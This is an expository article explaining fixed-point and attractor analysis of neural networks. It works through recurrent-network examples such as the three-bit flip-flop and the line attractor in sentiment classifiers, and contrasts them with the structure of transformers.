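# Fixed-point and attractor analysis: from recurrent networks to transformers

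## Dynamical systems, recurrent networks and transformers: the terms needed

Fixed-point analysis is a method for working out how a trained neural network performs its task. It treats the network as a dynamical system, which is a set of numbers with a rule for how they change over time, and looks for fixed points, the sets of values that the rule leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, even a complicated rule is almost linear, which makes it easier to analyze. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), showed how to do this for recurrent neural networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and carry a set of numbers forward between items. Most large language models are now transformers, which carry information forward differently, and it is not obvious where to look for a fixed point in a transformer.

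Neuroscientists adopted the dynamical view because they could now record many neurons at once, and because they could not agree on how to interpret the activity of single neurons, especially in motor cortex. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) describes the hope that fairly simple patterns across a population would explain activity that looked complex in single neurons. Neuroscientists could also train a recurrent network on an animal's task or neural recordings and study it in place of the brain circuit, because they could read its equations and vary its inputs freely.

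### One number and one rule

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determine everything it does next. For example, if a system has a single number, h, which becomes 0.5h + 1 at every step, its state is h. The rule for updating the state is the *update map*, written F, so here F(h) = 0.5h + 1.

The update map h → 0.5h + 1 takes a starting state of 10 through 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and a starting state of −6 through −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Both sequences approach 2, and a system that starts at 2 stays there, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A state that the update map leaves unchanged is called a *fixed point*. This system has only one, because h = 2 is the only solution of h = 0.5h + 1.

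Every starting state converges to 2 because its distance from 2 halves at each step. If h = 2 + d, the next state is 0.5(2 + d) + 1, which is 2 + 0.5d. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the original perturbation d remains, whatever its size.

The slope of F at the fixed point, 0.5, determines the outcome of that calculation. If the rule is changed to 1.5h − 1, 2 is still a fixed point, but a state of 2.1 moves to 2.15, then to 2.225, and keeps moving away. The fixed point is therefore *stable* under the original rule and *unstable* under the new one. Under the rule "h becomes h", which has a slope of exactly 1, every number is a fixed point, so a system pushed to 7 stays at 7. If an input is added, so that h becomes h + x, the state is a running total of all inputs so far. A recurrent network can hold on to a quantity by using a slope very close to 1.

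A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of *attractor*. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The set may be a single point, a continuous line or ring of fixed points, a loop that the state travels around forever, or a set on which the state moves chaotically. In a noisy system, the state stays near the attractor rather than exactly on it, and noise can eventually drive it away altogether.

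The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to it. For 0.5h + 1, the basin of 2 is the entire number line, so the long-run state doesn't depend on the starting state. When a system has several attractors, the starting state can determine which one it reaches. For example, the rule that x becomes x²(3 − 2x) has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. From 0.4 the state goes to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and on down to 0, while from 0.6 it goes to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and on up to 1. The fixed point at 0.5 is unstable because the slope there is 1.5. Between 0 and 1 it marks the border between the two basins, so the long-run state depends on which side of 0.5 the system started on.

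That example comes from *Attraction and Repulsion*, a chapter of lecture notes by the mathematician John Milnor that shows how many definitions of "attractor" are in use. Milnor requires that the update map send an attracting set onto itself, that states starting close enough to the set stay close, and that every state in some neighbourhood converge to it. The third requirement does not imply the second. In Milnor's counterexample, a map of the circle, every point ends up at 0, but a point just past 0 travels the whole way round first. The notes also record that a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word because to them it implied a purposeful mechanism steering the system. Milnor replies that "attractor" describes where typical sequences of states go, and that nothing in the attractor pulls them there.

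### Many numbers at once

The state of a neural network is a vector, often with hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single slope no longer describes what F does to a small perturbation. The *Jacobian* takes over that job. It is a matrix J whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number of the next state changes as the j-th number of the present state changes. Near a fixed point h*, a small perturbation δ obeys

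F(h* + δ) ≈ h* + Jδ

because the terms that this leaves out involve squares and higher powers of δ, which are tiny when δ is small. One step turns δ into Jδ, two steps turn it into J²δ, and so on. In the scalar example J is the single number 0.5 and the approximation is exact.

Along an *eigenvector* v, the matrix J only stretches or shrinks a perturbation, so Jv = λv, where the number λ is the *eigenvalue*. In a system that moves in discrete steps, the part of a perturbation that lies along v is multiplied by λ to the power k after k steps. That part decays if the magnitude of λ is below 1, persists if it is near 1, and grows if it is above 1. Small differences near 1 have large effects over many steps. After 100 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of a perturbation, 0.99 leaves 37% and 0.999 leaves 90%, while 1.01 multiplies it by 2.7.

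For a network that reads text, the magnitude of an eigenvalue λ can be converted into a length of memory. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses the time constant τ = |1/log|λ||, the number of steps a decaying perturbation takes to fall to about 37% of its size. The paper's networks take one step per token (a word or a piece of one), so τ is measured in tokens. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory of about one and a half tokens, and 0.99 gives about a hundred.

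Eigenvalues can also be complex. The state then spirals or circles around the fixed point, and the magnitude still determines whether the motion dies out. A fixed point with some eigenvalues above 1 in magnitude and others below is a *saddle*: it attracts in some directions and repels in others. Sussillo and Barak note that a saddle with just one unstable direction can attract states from a large region and then send them to two different attractors, depending on which side they leave by. In many dimensions, such a saddle plays a role similar to that of the border at 0.5.

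The linear approximation holds only near the fixed point, and how near depends on the network. The eigenvalue rule also describes only long-run behavior. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, so every perturbation eventually dies away. But a perturbation of (0, 1) grows from length 1 to length 10 after one step, then shrinks to 9 after two and 6.1 after three. A stable system can therefore look unstable over the first few steps. Matrices that can produce this temporary growth are *non-normal*, which means that their eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another.

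Much of the neuroscience literature works in continuous time, where F gives the velocity of the state rather than its next value. A fixed point is then a state with F(x) = 0, and stability requires eigenvalues with negative real parts. Sussillo and Barak describe their method in continuous time and say that it also applies easily to networks with discrete steps.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has the form

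h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

where h(t) is the state at step t and x(t) is the input, for example a vector standing for the current word. In the plainest version F multiplies h by one matrix of weights and x by another, adds the results and passes each entry through a squashing function. More elaborate designs add gates that control how much of the old state survives, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues write all four of the designs they study in this one form. Training sets the weights, and after that F stays as it is. It is the same function at the first word of a film review and at the two-hundredth. The state also keeps its size, so a network with 500 numbers in its state has 500 numbers in which to carry whatever it retains from a sentence or from a book.

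F depends on the input x as well as the state h, so its fixed points can change with the input. For example, if a scalar rule updates h to 0.5h + x, the fixed point is 0 when x is held at 0, 2 when x is held at 1, and 6 when x is held at 3. Each constant input defines its own dynamical system with its own fixed points, and if x keeps changing, there may be no state at which the system can rest. For a memory task in which inputs were brief pulses, Sussillo and Barak looked for fixed points with the input switched off. Another of their networks produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a steady input. They had to include that input in the search, because the fixed points they found did not exist without it.

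A system is *autonomous* if it applies the same update map at every step. No brain circuit is strictly autonomous, because other circuits and the outside world constantly act on it. Khona and Fiete therefore require only "effectively autonomous" behaviour, meaning that over the period of interest the inputs stay constant and do not favour some candidate attractor states over others.

### Transformers

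A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this computation in terms of the *residual stream*, which consists of one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

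Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values and adds a transformed version of it to the current token's residual stream. A layer has many heads, which run in parallel. The second part is a feedforward network, or MLP, which processes each position separately.

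*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a notation with two indices, one for the layer and one for the position, that is useful here. Let z(l, i) be the residual stream after layer l at position i. Then, in a slightly simplified form:

z′(l, i) = z(l−1, i) + attention_l applied to z(l−1, 1), …, z(l−1, i)

z(l, i) = z′(l, i) + MLP_l applied to z′(l, i)

The subscripts on attention and MLP show that each layer has its own weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, passes a token through 96 layers with 96 different sets of weights. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds it in as the next input.

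Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a new token never changes the keys and values of the tokens before it. Programs therefore store them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) show the contrast with a recurrent network by writing the update as adding one key and one value to the end of the cache at each layer. After 1,000 tokens, the cache holds 1,000 keys and 1,000 values at every layer. Caching only saves computation, since a program that recomputed every key and value from the text would give the model the same information.

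The two indices of z(l, i) give two directions in which to follow the computation. The *depth axis* follows a single token from layer to layer. The vector's dimension stays the same, but the weights change at every step, and the steps end at the last layer. The *token axis* runs from each token to the next. Here a single step is a pass through the whole stack of layers, with the same weights each time, and the steps continue for as long as the text does. Each step passes the newly sampled token and a growing cache to the next.

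### What fixed-point analysis needs

The method rests on four conditions, which a recurrent network satisfies so easily that papers about such networks seldom spell them out.

1. The system applies the same map at every step. Suppose it alternates between 0.5h + 1, with fixed point 2, and 0.5h + 3, with fixed point 6. It settles at neither, and ends up hopping between about 3.3 and 4.7.
2. The state has a fixed size. A list of 101 numbers cannot equal a list of 100, so a state that gains an entry at every step can never be one that the map leaves unchanged. Nor does a Jacobian have eigenvalues unless it is square.
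3. The analyst can hold the input constant. Otherwise the update map itself shifts from step to step, and the first condition fails too.
4. The system runs for enough steps that its long-run behaviour matters. An eigenvalue of 0.9 still leaves 73% of a perturbation after three steps. If the process stops there, it hardly matters which attractor the state was heading for, and temporary growth of the non-normal kind may matter more.

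Along the depth axis, a standard transformer does not meet the first condition, and it may not meet the fourth because of its number of layers. Along the token axis, it does not meet the second, at least if the cache is the state, and the input is hard to hold constant when each input is a token the model has just produced. Some variants come closer to meeting the conditions. Looped transformers, for instance, meet the first along the depth axis because they apply the same block of layers several times.

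## How fixed points are found in a trained recurrent network

A recurrent network with a steady input meets all four conditions, but nobody can solve for the fixed points of a thousand coupled units by hand. Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimization problem, which computers handle well. Their method finds unstable fixed points as readily as stable ones, and the unstable ones explained much of the behaviour of the networks they studied.

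### The speed function

Sussillo and Barak work in continuous time, so F(x) here is the velocity of the state x. They define the function

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the square of the speed. It is never negative, and it is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. An optimizer that keeps adjusting x to make q smaller will therefore often end at a fixed point. For a network that moves in discrete steps, the change over one step takes the place of the velocity. If F is the update map again, q becomes ½|F(h, x) − h|², as in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), which summarizes the method.

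The procedure runs as follows.

1. Hold the input constant.
2. Run the network on its task, save the states it passes through, and pick a random sample of them as starting points. Fixed points near these states are the ones most likely to bear on the task.
3. Minimize q from each starting point.
4. Keep the end points at which q is below a threshold, and merge duplicates.
5. Compute the Jacobian of F at each remaining point, and find its eigenvalues.
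6. Sort the points by how many of their eigenvalues have a positive real part. An attractor has none, a saddle has some, and at a repeller all of them are positive.

In continuous time, a perturbation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes by a factor of e^(λt) after time t. The perturbation grows only if the real part of λ is positive, which is why the last step uses the sign of the real part. The size of the imaginary part gives the speed of any rotation.

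The Jacobian is easy to compute. In Sussillo and Barak's networks, unit i changes at the rate −x_i + Σ_j W_ij tanh(x_j) plus its input, where W holds the recurrent weights. The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian is W_ij times the slope of tanh at x_j, with 1 subtracted on the diagonal. When x_j is far from zero, tanh is nearly flat, so a small change in x_j barely affects the other units.

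Researchers choose the threshold by judgement, and their values vary widely. Sussillo and Barak set their optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for two of their tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts any point with q below 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026), which infers dynamics from neural recordings, uses a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. *JEDI* uses a modified version of FixedPointFinder, the package in which Golub and Sussillo (2018) automated the procedure. FixedPointFinder now supports both PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common neural-network libraries.

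The resulting list may be incomplete, because a fixed point that no starting state leads to will not appear on it. If every unit's response is piecewise linear, fixed points can be found more directly. The network is then exactly linear within each of many regions, and ordinary algebra gives the fixed point of each region. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that the computation grows only polynomially if the weight matrix has low rank. With N units and rank R, solving on the order of N^R small linear systems yields every fixed point. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) presents SCYFI, a heuristic search for fixed points and cycles in piecewise-linear networks.

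### Why running the network misses saddles

A more obvious way to find a fixed point is to run the network until its state stops changing, which works for attractors. Running the equations backwards works for repellers, because reversing time flips the sign of every eigenvalue. Neither method works for saddles, which have eigenvalues of both signs whether time runs forwards or backwards, so the state escapes.

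Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

x₁′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂

x₂′ = x₁/2 − x₂

The second rate is zero when x₂ = x₁/2. Substituting this into the first rate and setting it to zero gives (1 − x₁²)x₁/2 = 0, so x₁ is 0, 1 or −1, and the fixed points are (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2). The Jacobian has rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (1/2, −1).

At (0, 0) the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1/2, −1). Its eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0 and are about 0.37 and −1.37, so this point is a saddle. At each of the other two points the rows are (−1, 0) and (1/2, −1) and both eigenvalues are −1, so the point is an attractor.

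The starting state (0.1, 0) is close to the saddle. The velocity there is (0, 0.05), so x₂ begins to rise, x₁ rises with it, and the system moves to the attractor at (1, 1/2). Gradient descent on q from the same state ends at the saddle instead. Because q uses the squared velocity, it doesn't distinguish between moving towards the saddle and moving away from it. Near (0, 0), q is approximately ½|Jx|², a bowl with its lowest point at the saddle.

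A simulation would reach the saddle only if it began exactly on the curve of states that flow into the saddle. With an eigenvalue of 0.37, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 38 units of time.

### When a slow point is good enough

Sometimes the optimizer stops where q is small but not zero. To decide whether a linear description still makes sense at such a slow point x*, Sussillo and Barak expand the velocity around it:

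F(x* + δ) = F(x*) + Jδ + ½δF″(x*)δ + …

The first term is the leftover drift, the second is the linear part and the third is the curvature. The linear part has to outweigh both of the others:

|Jδ| > |F(x*)|

|Jδ| > |½δF″(x*)δ|

The first inequality rules out perturbations so small that the drift exceeds the linear term, and the second rules out perturbations so large that the curvature term exceeds it. The drift is zero at a true fixed point, so the linear description holds there for arbitrarily small perturbations, whereas at a slow point it holds at best for perturbations of intermediate size.

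Sussillo and Barak's example is the system x₁′ = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a), x₂′ = x₁ − x₂. When a is negative, the system has an attractor and a saddle. These merge as a rises to zero, and when a is positive the system has no fixed point. With a = 0.3, q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where the velocity is (−0.15, −0.15). They call this minimum the "ghost" of a fixed point. Trajectories from a wide area funnel into a common path there and slow down.

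The Jacobian at the ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 0 along the direction (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1), although the paper gives the second as −√2. For perturbations along (1, −1), both inequalities hold at lengths between about 0.11 and 4, so within that range the linear approximation correctly describes a rapid return to the common path. Along (1, 1), the linear term vanishes, so neither inequality can hold. The state drifts in this direction, and the analysis is useful only if the drift is slow compared with the task. Sussillo and Barak report that in practice they could neglect the drift.

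### The three-bit flip-flop

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to act as three flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Each of the network's three inputs is usually zero but occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs has to keep the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network needs 2³ = 8 distinct memories.

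Sussillo and Barak ran the network through every transition between memories, sampled 600 states from those runs, and minimized q from each with the pulses off. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. When they started the network just to either side of one of these saddles, it settled into one of two memories. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and "no obvious utility".

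To check that the network uses the saddles when it switches, they took the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and increased the size of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the path of the state passed closer and closer to a saddle, until the state switched to the new memory. This is expected if the saddle sits on the border between the two basins, because a state exactly on the border flows along it into the saddle, and a state slightly to one side follows nearly the same path before turning away. The test covers only one of the 24 transitions that flip a single bit, but it links the saddle to the network's behavior under real input.

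A flip-flop built by hand makes it clearer why saddles accompany memories. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, constructed one from two units. In its simplest form each unit independently follows the rule h → tanh(3h), which has stable fixed points near +0.995 and −0.995 and an unstable one at 0. Two units therefore have nine fixed points between them:

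- four memories, with both units near ±0.995
- four saddles, with one unit at 0
- one repeller, with both units at 0.

When Ceni and colleagues coupled the units weakly, the states that flow into the saddles still formed the borders between the basins. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) reports the same arrangement in a Hopfield network, an older design that stores patterns as attractors.

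Three independent units would have 27 fixed points arranged like a cube: eight memories at the corners, 12 saddles with one unstable direction on the edges, six more saddles on the faces and a repeller in the middle. Sussillo and Barak's trained network had 16 saddles with one unstable direction instead of 12, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them.

Fixed points can also explain a network's mistakes. Ceni and colleagues trained a 500-unit network on a two-bit flip-flop task and noticed small errors in its otherwise accurate output. They searched for fixed points and found two surplus attractors. At one of them, the output was (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the correct (−1, −1), and the network made a visible error when its state entered that attractor's basin. Measuring the network's average error would not have revealed this cause.

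Finding the saddles locates only part of the border, however. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, point out that q is zero at the fixed points but has no special value along the rest of the border, which they call the separatrix. They train a second neural network to represent a function ψ that grows exponentially as the state moves, so that ψ′ = λψ for some positive λ. Such a function can be zero all along the border. For example, the one-variable system x′ = x − x³ has attractors at 1 and −1 and a border at x = 0. One solution is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero at that border.

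They applied the method to a 64-unit network trained on a one-bit flip-flop and used ψ to find a small push that would flip the memory. The push was shorter than the one needed when they aimed straight at the other attractor. They also built a system with two stable cycles and no fixed points. Minimizing q would be useless for this system, but their method still recovered the border. They offer no guarantee of the method's accuracy and recommend using it alongside fixed-point analysis.

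### Flip-flops in other networks

The fixed points found in a single network might reflect an unusual solution. To test this, the group that studied sentiment classifiers trained 2,880 networks on the three-bit flip-flop, using four designs and 64 to 256 units (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*). They reduced each network to a graph whose nodes are its fixed points and whose arrows give the probability of moving from one to another after a small push. The graphs were very similar across designs, even though the detailed geometry of the states differed. A typical network had eight attractors, along with saddles that had one, two or three unstable directions. The comparison excluded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, fewer than 10% of the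 total.

The task does not require this solution, though ordinary training may favour it. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, began with 64-unit networks that had the usual eight stable fixed points. They repeatedly moved the weights a little in directions that barely affect the output, then corrected any change in the output with a few steps of gradient descent. Eventually the eight fixed points disappeared, while accuracy stayed above 0.999. Each memory was now a region of state space in which the state kept drifting, mostly in directions that do not affect the output. That two networks behave alike is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

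### The sine-wave generator

In the flip-flop, the state spends most of its time near a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak also wanted to know whether the method would work in a network whose state does not stay near one. They trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per second, with a steady input to select the frequency. For each frequency, with that input on, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state follows. The four slowest frequencies had a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside.

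All 51 central points had two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The two unstable eigenvalues formed a complex pair, a + bi and a − bi, with a small positive a, so the state spirals slowly outwards while turning at b radians per second. In each case b closely matched the frequency the network was supposed to produce. The linear approximation explains the timing of the wave but not its size, because under that approximation alone the state would spiral outwards forever, so something nonlinear has to stop the growth.

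The match is surprising because the loops lie far from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak checked the second inequality and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term for all 51 loops. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the task with their larger population and again found one fixed point per frequency, with a mildly unstable rotation around it. The predicted frequencies were slightly off, and the size of the error depended on the network's design.

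### Storing continuous values

Eight separate attractors can store three bits, but not a continuous value. In a third task, Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses it received, where each pulse had a random value between −1 and 1. The network therefore had to store two continuous values. A perfect solution would be a plane of fixed points, with one point for each pair of values.

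The trained network had only two fixed points, surrounded by a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with q below 10⁻⁴. At each slow point, two eigenvalues were close to zero, and perturbations in the other 98 directions decayed quickly. The state drifted noticeably along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but the drift hardly mattered in an ordinary trial of about 30 seconds.

Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a set of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and at each moment used the system for the point nearest the current state. When a pulse arrives, the network has to store the new value and move the previous one into second place. The linear systems reproduced the new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and the previous value with an error of 0.074. These errors are about 2% and 22% of 0.33, the variance of values spread evenly between −1 and 1.

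## The line attractor in sentiment classifiers

A network can judge fairly well whether a review is favorable by storing one continuous value, the balance of good and bad words so far. It can hold this value with a *line attractor*, a continuous line of fixed points. The network's state is drawn toward the line but can rest anywhere along it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an approximate line attractor in nearly every network they trained to classify reviews.

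### Twelve networks and a line

They trained each of four designs on three datasets. Three of the designs have gates: the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the simpler update-gate RNN. The fourth, the "vanilla" RNN, has none. The datasets were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. After a network has read the last token, the readout multiplies the state h by a vector of weights w and adds a constant. The sign of the result gives the predicted sentiment. The figures below come from the paper's main example, the LSTM trained on Yelp.

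Plots of single units over the course of a review look like noise, but principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, shows a simpler structure. Across the states from 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions held about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews spread over far more directions, so this structure came from training. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) reports something similar for the weights of a two-layer LSTM trained on film reviews. A rank-10 part of the weight change from training, added to the initial random weights, was enough to reach the final training accuracy.

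In the plane of the first two components, the state starts near the middle and drifts towards one end or the other. Words such as "amazing" push it one way and words such as "horrible" push it the other, while neutral words barely move it.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then searched for fixed points with the input set to zero. They found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸ for each design. The points lay along a curve whose main direction nearly matched that of w, so a position on the curve corresponds to a score. When they started the network from a state it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. So the state is usually close to the curve during a review.

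Zero input does not correspond to any word, and a NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked whether an average word would be a more natural choice. The published version reports that linearizing around the average word vector gave the same results, which is unsurprising because that vector is within 0.008 of zero.

### What one word leaves behind

A row of slow points could store a score, but to show how words change the score we need the linear approximation. Near a fixed point h* it involves two Jacobians. One is the matrix J from before, which carries a perturbation of the state forward by one step. The other is the *input Jacobian*, J_in, which gives the rate at which each number in the next state changes with each number in the input. If δ is the distance from h*, then

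δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t) + J_in x(t)

A word x first displaces the state by J_in x. At every later step, J multiplies that displacement and the new word adds its own. After k more words, the contribution of x is J^k J_in x. Because these contributions sum, we can track each one separately.

To find J^k, write J = RΛL. The columns of R are the *right eigenvectors* r_a, which are the ordinary eigenvectors. Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal. L is the inverse of R, and its rows ℓ_aᵀ are the *left eigenvectors*. Since LR is the identity matrix, J² = RΛLRΛL = RΛ²L, and in the same way J^k = RΛ^kL. The word's contribution is therefore

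J^k J_in x = Σ_a λ_a^k (ℓ_aᵀ J_in x) r_a

with one term for each *eigenmode*, that is, each eigenvalue with its two eigenvectors. The number ℓ_aᵀ J_in x is the amount of the word that enters mode a. The factor λ_a^k is the fraction left after k steps, and r_a is the direction in state space that holds it.

Left and right eigenvectors coincide for a symmetric matrix, but they can point in quite different directions when J is non-normal. If J has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), the right eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0) and the left one is (1, 1), so the first axis is a line of fixed points. A push of (0, 1) is perpendicular to that line, but it becomes (0.5, 0.5) after one step and (0.75, 0.25) after two, and converges to (1, 0), where it is stored in full. A push of (1, −1) has a component along the line, but it halves at every step and decays to zero because its dot product with (1,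 1) is zero. The left eigenvector thus determines how much of a push the network retains, and the right eigenvector determines the direction in which it is stored.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the product ℓ₁ᵀ J_in x and the right eigenvector r₁ for the slowest mode. They used the weights of a separate word-counting classifier to choose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At fixed points all along the line, the product had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones. The eigenvector r₁ pointed along the line.

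If λ₁ is close to 1 and the other modes have decayed, each word adds roughly (ℓ₁ᵀ J_in x)(w·r₁) to the final score, regardless of its position in the review. The score is then approximately a sum of fixed word weights, as in a *bag-of-words* classifier, which ignores word order.

### How long the memory lasts

The magnitude of λ^k is e^(−k/τ), where τ is the time constant defined earlier. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the remaining modes decayed faster. The average Yelp review has about 175 words.

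A word ten tokens into such a review has 165 tokens still to come. By the end, the 1,000-token mode keeps e^(−0.165), or about 85%, of the word's effect. A 100-token mode keeps about 19%, and a 10-token mode keeps less than a ten-millionth. The eigenvalues of these modes are 0.999, 0.990 and 0.905, respectively. Only a few modes can carry information from the start of a review to its end, which is consistent with the small number of directions that the states occupy.

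The slowest time constant varies along the line attractor from hundreds to thousands of tokens, so earlier evidence fades faster at some positions than at others.

In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) explain why training produces one very slow mode in a simpler case, a linear network that learns to keep a slowly leaking total of a random signal. If the initial weights are small, training first aligns the input and readout vectors. One eigenvalue then separates from the rest and grows until its rate of decay matches the target. They call the result a "detuned line attractor" because the total still leaks a little. Their theory doesn't cover a nonlinear LSTM, but the Yelp network ended up with much the same arrangement.

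### Where the linear description fails

To check the approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed each next state with both the LSTM and the linear system at the nearest fixed point. The two results typically differed by around 10% of the length of the state vector. Over many steps these errors accumulated, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the LSTM did. This is perhaps to be expected from a line attractor, because an error along the line persists for the same reason that a word's effect does.

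A linear model trained directly on the reviews scored only about 3% below the LSTM, so the task barely requires a nonlinear network. But linearizing this particular LSTM does not produce a linear model that performs that well.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, attribute part of the problem to the choice of fixed point, since the nearest one isn't always the right one to linearize around. They trained a recurrent network together with a linearized copy of it and a small auxiliary network that chooses the point to linearize around at each step. On a three-bit memory task and an integration task, the copy's error over whole trials was lower than the standard method's error in predicting single steps. But on the memory task, the joint training also changed the network's fixed points, so some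 of the method's accuracy may come from producing networks that are easier to linearize. The paper does not test the method on sentiment.

The test accuracies from the 2019 paper show how much there is left to explain once the line attractor has done its work.

| Dataset | Bag of words | Vanilla RNN | Update-gate RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
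| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

The gated networks beat the bag of words by about two percentage points on Yelp, but the bag of words beat every recurrent network on IMDB. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) later reported higher IMDB scores. There the LSTM beat the bag of words, 91.6% to 89.5%, and the other three networks scored within 0.2 points of the bag of words.

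The line attractor was a very common solution among these networks, but the vanilla network trained on Yelp was an exception. Its states showed an unstable oscillation, and it performed slightly worse than the bag-of-words model.

### How "not" and "extremely" work

The 2019 paper did not explain how a network handles "not bad" and could only speculate that some unknown mechanism detected such pairs. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked to see at least what the phrase did to the network's state. In the follow-up, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points in the gated networks, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. It hardly changed in the vanilla network, so that network had not been using word order.

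The sum over eigenmodes cannot explain negation, because in that sum "good" has the same effect whatever came before it. Negation requires J_in to be different just after "not".

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first studied modifier words in an artificial language. Its ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to output the running total over random sequences of 50 words. The GRU developed a line attractor, and the two modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", matching the rules of the language. Deleting one fast-decaying mode from the state removed the effect of "extremely" on a following "bad", and deleting a pair of oscillating modes removed the effect of "not".

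To find modifiers in real reviews, which don't come with a list of them, they fed each of the 10,000 most common words to the Yelp-trained GRU from a state on the line and measured how much J_in changed. Large changes followed "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". They also followed "zero" and "two", which is understandable in a dataset full of phrases like "zero stars", and "poisoning", which is harder to explain.

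The states that followed these modifiers lay almost entirely in a plane, with two directions holding 96.2% of their variance. Negating words were on one side of the plane and intensifying words on the other. The effect of the displacement was calculated for 200 strongly positive or negative words. "The" barely changed their contributions to the score. "Extremely" strengthened the contributions of both kinds of word, while "not" lowered those of positive words and raised those of negative words.

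The top two principal components of the network's states do not capture these excursions, so an analyst who looked only at those components would have found the line attractor but missed how the network processes negation.

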